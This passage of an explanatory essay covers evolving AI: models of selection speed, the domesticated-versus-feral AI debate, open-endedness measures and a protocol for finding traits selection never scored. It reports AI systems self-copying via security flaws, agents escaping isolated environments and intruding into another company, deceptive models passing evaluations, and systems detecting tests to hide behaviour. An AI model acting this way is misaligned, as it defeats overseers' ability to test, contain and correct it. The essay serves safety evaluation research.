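Here λ is the fraction of the distance that learning closes, ρ is the largest fraction that one variant can close, and U is the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, one for each variant. With λ = 0.1, ρ = 0.5 and U = 0.5, a distance of 20 percentage points shrinks to 0.9 × 0.75 × 20 = 13.5. Without variants, it would shrink to 18.

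Lo and Zhao measured how long each population took to eliminate 99% of the shortfall in growth caused by not behaving in the best way. With these settings, Darwinian evolution took about 145 generations on average, Lamarckian evolution 22, and agent-directed evolution 6.2 with one variant or 3.9 with ten. In the Darwinian population, most of that time passed while a rare lineage became common. The order could change, since learning that closed less than about 8% of the distance to the best behavior per generation would be slower in the long run than natural selection alone.

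If the evaluator has the wrong target, agents approach it as quickly as they would the right one, and adding variants only speeds this up. Their measured performance keeps improving while their true performance settles below the best possible level. In this model, natural selection eventually corrects the error because reproduction still depends on the real environment and one lineage has the right behaviour from the start.

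That correction can be very slow. Suppose the best share is actually 60% but the evaluator's target is 65%. The correct lineage has a growth advantage of about 0.5% per generation, so if it starts as one individual in 10,000, it needs roughly 1,700 generations to become common. In many AI systems this correction does not happen at all, because the evaluator's score also decides which agents get copied.

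The model assumes that every variant moves towards the target and none does harm, which is optimistic about search. It also includes only one behaviour, so it can't represent a correlated change in a second trait. It therefore explains how quickly agents can pursue a mistaken criterion, but not how quickly they might lose refusals that the criterion doesn't measure.

### Domesticated or feral AI

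A 2026 dispute in the journal PNAS was about whether people will continue to decide which AI systems reproduce. The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels had published a paper there on "evolvable AI", which its abstract, as reproduced by The Living Library, defines as AI whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can evolve. The paper contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

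The main worry in *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, is that AI evolution directed by people could escape their control. Animal breeders mostly selected for traits that don't affect whether people can control an animal, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may help a system deceive people or escape control. Any imperfect control also selects for traits that get around it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

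In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry and his co-author Simon Friederich argued that evolution makes AI selfish only if AI "goes feral" and reproduces without human supervision. Boudry later applied this argument to the PNAS paper in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* and concluded that present AI is domesticated. The PNAS paper describes the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry points out that people chose the coding benchmarks that determine which of its agents have offspring. He also notes that decades of selection have made chess programs far better than any human player without making them harder to control.

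The chess example shows that ability alone doesn't produce a drive to escape. It is weaker evidence about agents that can write software and use networks, because a chess program can't copy itself.

Much of the disagreement is about who controls reproduction when anyone can download a model. Müller and colleagues regard a world of freely copied and modified models as closer to ecology than to farming. Boudry compares it to medieval farming, in which many farmers bred their own crops without central direction. Control can also be partial. *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, from Human Progress, classifies house cats as only partly domesticated because most roam unsupervised.

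*Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes measuring whether a system can create new instances of itself, pass on changes, produce variation, undergo selection, and reach outside resources such as cloud computers. The Darwin Gödel Machine passes on and varies its agents' code under selection, but the agents depend on a surrounding program to choose which of them become parents. A system whose agents could rent their own servers and start modified copies there would be much closer to evolving outside human control.

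Müller and colleagues have evidence that some of these abilities exist. *Reply to Boudry* (2026) cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws. Boudry claims that no AI lineage reproduces on its own outside such experiments. Both can be true, since a system may be able to copy itself without having founded a lineage that varies and persists.

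Brennan and colleagues describe an OpenAI evaluation in the summer of 2026 in which about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate between their isolated environments, and about 700 took part in an intrusion into another company's systems. The incident is evidence of failed containment but not of independent reproduction, because OpenAI had created the agents.

The two sides also differ on whether deception helps an AI system spread. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry argues that current models only imitate deceptive people, because fooling people doesn't affect whether a model gets copied. Boudry adds elsewhere that developers retrain models that appear deceptive. But retraining can remove only the deception that developers detect. If a deceptive model passes an evaluation that an honest one fails, and developers keep the one that passed, deception has affected which model gets copied.

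Complete control over reproduction doesn't prevent this, since Ofria had it and the Avida organisms still evolved ways past the speed test. But keeping that control also made it possible to find the problem and change the rules, which supports Boudry in one respect.

Müller and colleagues object that developers can test only the behaviour of complex systems, not their inner workings, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry accepts this limitation but replies that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because if an agent fails disastrously once in 100,000 uses, 1,000 tests will miss the failure 99% of the time. By the time it occurs, developers may already have made thousands of copies of the agent.

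Both sides support a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents, but they differ on how bad a release would be. Boudry expects a continuing arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with well-behaved AI helping the defenders. Müller and colleagues warn that evolving AI could replace or dominate humans, partly because it can inherit learned improvements and redesign itself. Lo and Zhao's results support the narrower point that biological evolution is a poor guide to how many generations AI would need, but don't show that selfish behaviour would evolve quickly.

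*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a further model, of what might happen if control weakened gradually. It assumes that helping people reduces an AI lineage's own growth. Selection can still favour helpful behaviour if copies of the lineage tend to fail together and people are more likely to restore those that have helped them. This incentive disappears if people can't tell helpful systems from selfish ones accurately enough, or if the systems become able to restore themselves.

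Penalties work only within limits in this model. Weak penalties don't deter selfish behaviour, while very strong ones, combined with imperfect evaluation, can make appearing compliant or evading control more advantageous than complying. Even where penalties produce good behaviour, it erodes after they end unless people continue to reward it.

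## How to test an evolved system for unselected behaviour

Checking whether evolution is still producing new traits requires a different test from checking whether a system has traits that its score never measured. New traits may be harmless, and a population that stopped evolving long ago can still have a dangerous one. Artificial life researchers have worked on measuring continued novelty since the 1990s.

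### Counting how long things last

Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, measure evolution by how long its products last. The researcher chooses *components* to track, such as genes, genotypes or species. Each component has a counter that rises by one at every time step in which the component exists, and this count is its *activity*. They then calculate three statistics:

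- *Diversity* is the number of components present.
- *Mean activity* is their total activity divided by diversity.
- *New activity* is the activity of components that have only just lasted long enough to count as adaptations, divided by diversity.

Useless components can also last for a while by luck. To find out how long, Bedau and colleagues run a *neutral shadow*, a second population with the same mutation rate and the same timing of births and deaths. In the shadow, the program chooses at random which members reproduce and which die, so being well adapted doesn't help anything survive. The researchers count a component in the real run as an adaptation once it reaches an age more typical of the real run than of the shadow.

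Over a long run, the shadow population drifts away from the real one and becomes a poor comparison. Channon, in *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, therefore resets the shadow to a copy of the real population at regular intervals. The procedure also subtracts each component's time in the shadow from its time in the real run. In this invented example, the components are four leg lengths present in a robot population at step 100:

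| Leg length | Steps present in real run | Steps present in shadow | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 cm | 90 | 20 | 70 |
| 15 cm | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| 18 cm | 30 | 5 | 25 |
| 21 cm | 10 | 30 | −20 |

Diversity is 4 and mean activity is 190/4 = 47.5, or 85/4 = 21.25 after subtracting the shadow. Channon uses the size of the most negative difference, here 20, as the threshold for an adaptation. Only the 12 cm and 18 cm legs exceed it. The 15 cm legs have lasted 60 steps, but they would have lasted almost as long by chance. If the 18 cm legs passed the threshold since the last measurement and the 12 cm legs passed it long ago, new activity is 25/4 = 6.25.

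Bedau and colleagues classify systems by the long-term trends in these statistics. Adaptive evolution is absent if new activity stays at zero. It is bounded if new adaptations keep appearing but diversity and mean activity level off, and unbounded if diversity also keeps growing. They classified the fossil record as unbounded, but not Holland's Echo at any of the settings they tried. They had no shadow for the fossils and assumed that any family of organisms that left fossils was well adapted. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which exaggerates the growth in diversity.

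Subtracting the shadow changed the outcome of a recent test. In the Tree of Life Simulation, agents on a grid move, eat each other and clone themselves, and they inherit settings such as speed and maximum lifespan. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, ran it 20 times for 2 million steps, treating each value of a setting as a component. Total activity seemed to grow without limit in eight runs, levelled off in four and was unclear in eight. After they subtracted the shadow, none of the 20 runs passed, and new activity was almost always zero. They judged the curves by eye and note that tracking whole agents or species might give a different result.

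The choice of components can also hide the most important changes. At the workshop that Taylor and colleagues describe, David Ackley objected that researchers who fix the components beforehand can't detect a major transition, such as single cells joining to form larger organisms. Bedau and colleagues accept this weakness but expect such events to leave traces at lower levels, such as a burst of new cell types. The problem is more serious for side effects, because a researcher who tracks only leg lengths won't notice the robots nodding.

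### Toy models that pass

In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built a series of very simple models to find out what a system needs to pass the activity test. In the third, parasite species spread over a grid of hosts. Hosts and parasites are strings of 32 ones and zeros, and a parasite's fitness is the number of positions where it matches its host. A new parasite can replace its neighbour if it fits the host at least as well. The hosts never change. Maley stopped each run when half the grid was full, arguing that life on Earth has not filled its available space either.

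Diversity, mean activity and new activity all rose in the third model, so Maley classified it as unbounded. That classification relies on extrapolation, because new activity was still lower than in the neutral shadow when the runs ended. Maley also concedes that nobody would accept this model as open-ended evolution. Its parasites only fill places that the designer provided, and they never do anything surprising. In a fourth model, where the hosts evolved too, new activity did exceed the shadow's.

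The fourth model also shows that the test can miss real adaptation. Hosts evolve defences against a successful parasite, so the parasite's genotype may disappear sooner than one that survives by luck in the shadow. Maley suggests also counting components that spread faster than chance would allow.

Channon's version of the test seems less prone to false positives. Stout and Spector tried to make it classify plainly non-lifelike systems as unbounded, such as drifting populations and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals, but every attempt failed. According to Channon, the only self-contained artificial system that has passed is Geb, Channon's own world of agents with evolving neural networks.

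Complexity in Geb grows only with the logarithm of the limits on population and network size. Channon estimates that a population of 6.4 quadrillion agents would reach about 53 active genes per agent, compared with about 20,000 genes in a nematode worm. The agents' behaviour also becomes hard to interpret as they evolve. Channon therefore recommends building systems whose behaviour people can see, and checking that behaviour against the statistics.

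### Change, novelty, complexity and ecology

Dolson, Vostinar and colleagues, in *The MODES Toolbox*, regard open-endedness as a matter of degree and measure several aspects of it separately. Instead of running a shadow, they wait a fixed number of generations and count only components that still have descendants. They also reduce each genome to the sites that matter, by replacing each site in turn with a blank and checking whether fitness falls. The toolbox then calculates four measures:

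- **Change** is the number of surviving components that were not in the previous measurement.
- **Novelty** is the number that were not in any earlier measurement.
- **Complexity** is the largest number of sites that matter in any surviving component.
- **Ecology** is the variety of the survivors, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each component's share.

Suppose A and B survive at the first measurement, B and C at the second, and A and C at the third. At the third measurement, change is 1 because A has returned, but novelty is 0. Ecology is 1 bit if A and C are equally common, but 0.47 bits if A makes up 90% of the survivors.

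Change and novelty are worth measuring separately. When Dolson and colleagues penalised similar genotypes on an NK landscape, change stayed high but novelty did not, apparently because populations kept returning to old genotypes. In Avida, complexity kept rising when the nine logic functions were rewarded. Without the rewards, it rose briefly, fell and levelled off.

Novelty can also be noise. In *TerraLingua*, the simulated society of language-model agents, artifacts were more often novel when resources were abundant or when writing used energy. But those artifacts scored 0.63 and 0.60 on a combined measure of complexity, against 0.68 under standard conditions. The paper concludes that novelty has to come with persistence, long lines of descent and rising complexity.

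Channon objects that the toolbox's filter doesn't remove components that survive by luck. Dolson and colleagues' own results support the objection, since a high mutation rate sustained novelty on NK landscapes partly because random drift preserved new lineages long enough to count. Without selection, it typically takes about 2N generations for all members of a population of N to descend from a single earlier individual, but Dolson and colleagues waited only N generations in many of their experiments. They accept some of this noise because drift is part of evolution and because a shadow is difficult to build for many systems.

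### Ceilings that later runs exceeded

These tests depend on deciding whether a curve has levelled off, which is easy to get wrong in a finite experiment. In *The Boundedness Illusion*, Wiser, Dolson and colleagues evolved ten Avida populations for 200,000 generations with rewards for 77 logic functions. They fitted two curves to each population's fitness, one that approaches a ceiling and one that slows down but has no ceiling. The curve with a ceiling fitted better in all ten cases.

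They then took the most common program from each of the ten populations and evolved it for another 200,000 generations in ten separate runs. Fitness exceeded the projected ceiling in 17 of the 100 new runs, and those 17 came from five of the populations. The population with the most such runs had a projected ceiling of about 2^48.5 times the original ancestor's fitness, and its best run reached about 2^73 times.

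An evolving population can seem to have reached a fitness ceiling because large improvements are rare. A program that performs a newly evolved function ten times can multiply its fitness by up to 2¹⁰. One population barely improved for more than 100,000 generations before fitness rose far above the apparent ceiling in several runs continued from it.

The other 83 runs don't confirm their ceilings, because a ceiling is a prediction about all future evolution and the researchers only doubled the time. Wiser and colleagues also argue that a series of mutations could in principle turn any program in the ten populations into any other, because all ten populations came from one ancestor through unbroken chains of working programs. The ten projected ceilings differed enormously, so at most one could be a real limit. A flat graph is therefore weak evidence that progress has permanently stopped, especially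 where progress comes in jumps.

### Surprise for an observer

Novelty can also mean that an observer keeps being surprised. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, consider someone who watches a system produce a series of artifacts, which could be robots, programs or texts. After watching until time t, the observer predicts the artifact at a later time T, with an expected error ℓ(t, T). The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

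- **Novelty.** For any t and any later T, there is an even later T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Some future artifact is always harder to predict.
- **Learnability.** If t < t′ < T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Watching for longer makes any given future artifact easier to predict.

Suppose someone has watched ten generations of robots and predicts their gait with an error of 3 for generation 20 and 5 for generation 30. After they watch five more generations, their error for generation 20 falls to 2. The robots meet the novelty condition because the later generation is harder to predict, and the learnability condition because watching more generations reduces the error. A television showing random static fails the novelty condition once the observer has learned that it is static. One that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the learnability condition, because earlier channels don't help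 to predict the next one.

Whether a system's behaviour counts as new depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who knew the perfect strategy for Go would find nothing new in a Go program's progress, while an average player would eventually be unable to learn from it. It also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent trained on a huge range of simulated 3D tasks, produced new abilities for about a month before its gains began to level off.

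Hughes and colleagues reply that the result is measurable once the observer is fixed, and they suggest people or language models as judges. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) adopts their definition despite its subjectivity, partly because it offers a structured way to identify risks relative to an observer. *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), however, follows Stepney and Hickinbotham in arguing that a truly open-ended system will move outside any measure defined beforehand.

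*An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (Zhu and Van Roy, 2026) raises another objection, that an agent could keep producing novel, learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. The paper instead measures the minimum information about its environment that an agent needs to earn a given reward. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep increasing this amount in proportion to time. An agent with only eight possible actions never needs more than three bits to choose the best one, so its environment is not open-ended, however much else there is to learn. This definition measures progress on the reward, so it ignores any side effect that earns no reward.

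A system can meet any of these definitions without anyone having tested all of its behaviour. Hughes and colleagues mention a search for weaknesses in Go programs modelled on AlphaZero, which plays better than any human. The search found winning strategies simple enough for amateurs to learn. A system can therefore keep surprising experts and still have a large gap in its abilities that its training never exposed.

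### A protocol for traits the score missed

To look for such gaps and for unwanted habits, designers have to examine the evolved system itself. Suppose they have bred a coding agent by copying the versions that fix the most bugs, and they want to know what else has changed. The numbers in this example are invented.

The designers start with tests that never affect which agents they copy. In these tests, the agent runs code downloaded from the internet without checking it in 30% of tasks. This shows that the agent does so under the conditions tested, but not that evolution caused it. The tests also reveal only behaviour that the agent has a chance to show. If the designers start rejecting agents that fail these tests, they need new tests that don't affect selection.

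Next, they give the same tests to the ancestor, which downloads unchecked code in only 2% of tasks, so the habit has grown since evolution began. To find out whether selection was responsible, they breed 20 lineages from the ancestor for the same number of generations, with the same kinds of mutation but parents chosen at random. These lineages average 5%, and none exceeds 9%, so mutation and drift alone probably don't explain the 30%. The comparison can't show whether selection favoured downloading itself or another trait that came with it.

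Random lineages are imperfect controls because they accumulate harmful mutations. An agent too damaged to use the internet downloads nothing, which would make drift look safer than it is. The designers could require every parent to be able to edit code, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did for its archive, but that is also selection. They should at least report how many random lineages still work.

They then repeat the evolution without one suspected source of selection, the tasks in which a software library is missing. They replace these with the same number of other tasks. Downloads now rise to only 6%, which shows that selection on the removed tasks produced most of the increase. To test whether downloading itself helped, they would need to block it in the original evolved agent and see whether its score falls. If two kinds of task could each produce the habit alone, removing only one would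 change nothing.

Some sources of selection are hard to remove on their own. Taking away a rival population, for example, removes both its variety and its ability to respond, so Zaman and colleagues also tried frozen and replayed parasites. Dolson and colleagues describe a similar approach to Chromaria, the world of coloured creatures, in which Soros removed three proposed conditions for open-ended evolution one at a time and found strong evidence that change and novelty depended on all of them.

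A scan of single mutations can show which parts of the system produce the behaviour. The designers delete each line of the code around the language model in turn and repeat the tests. Deleting an instruction to install whatever is missing cuts downloads to 3% and also lowers the number of faults fixed, so this line affects both traits. A scan can also reveal traits that a system lacks but could acquire through a single mutation.

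The scan misses combinations of changes. If either of two lines is enough to cause the downloads, deleting only one won't stop them. Dolson and colleagues note that the same problem can make fragile genomes look more complex than robust ones under their measure of complexity. An Avida program with 100 instructions of 26 possible kinds has 2,500 possible single changes, but about 3.1 million pairs of changes. A language model has billions of weights, so researchers can scan them only in large blocks.

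Finally, the designers repeat the experiment from the ancestor. If downloads rise sharply in 14 of 20 runs, the habit is a common result of this kind of selection rather than an accident of one lineage. They should count runs instead of agents, because a thousand agents from one run share most of their history. With few runs, the estimated frequency is imprecise. The step-counter in Avida evolved in one of 50 populations, which is compatible with a true frequency from about 0.05% to 11%. Restarting evolution from several points along one lineage, as Wiser and colleagues did from the end of their first runs, can also show when the habit became likely.

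### Looking for traits nobody has listed

Most of this protocol starts from a behaviour that someone already suspects. A language model could find others by reading records of the ancestor and the evolved agent doing the same tasks and describing any differences. It could also write new tasks, as the task-writing model in AC/DC does, but to provoke unusual behaviour. The Go example suggests that searching for ways to make a system fail can reveal failures that years of ordinary play would not.

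The designers should then check each suggested difference on new tasks, because a model that compares two large sets of records will always find some differences. If it suggests 1,000 differences, none of them real, and each check has a 5% false-alarm rate, about 50 will pass. The differences that pass need another round of testing.

The searching model may also share the evolved agent's blind spots, so the designers should use several different models and have people check a sample of the records.

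### What finding nothing means

Suppose the designers look for a dangerous behaviour in 300 independent trials and never see it. If the behaviour occurs with probability p, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance is 5% when p is about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the behaviour's frequency is about 1%. With no occurrences, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials:

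| Trials without an occurrence | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A bound of 1% is weak protection for a widely used system. If people use the agent a million times a day, the behaviour could still occur 10,000 times a day.

The trials also have to be independent. If the designers write ten tasks and run each 30 times, but the behaviour depends entirely on the task, they have only ten independent trials instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26%.

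The upper bound on the behaviour's frequency applies only to conditions like those in the trials. If a tenth of real use involves situations the designers never sampled, and the behaviour occurs every time in those situations, its overall frequency could be nearly 11% even though the bound for the tested conditions is 1%. The bound also applies only to the agent tested, not to other agents with the same score.

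A system that recognises tests weakens even this limited conclusion. Suppose it recognises a fraction q of the trials and suppresses the behaviour in those. The behaviour then appears in only (1 − q)p of the trials, so the upper bound on p becomes

1% / (1 − q)

If the system recognises 90% of the trials, the bound rises to 10%. If it recognises 99%, the bound is about 99%, which rules out almost nothing. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean trials gives a bound. The designers usually don't know what fraction of trials the system recognises, so they can't simply correct for it.

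A system that recognises a test may hide an ability, but seeing the behaviour even once still shows that the system is capable of it. The designers can also check for recognition directly by giving tests the features of real use, giving real tasks the features of tests, and comparing what the system does. For example, setting the input to zero would have exposed the self-copying programs that used a register to tell when they were under test. But the designers have to guess which feature the system uses, and Ofria had overlooked the one his digital organisms used.
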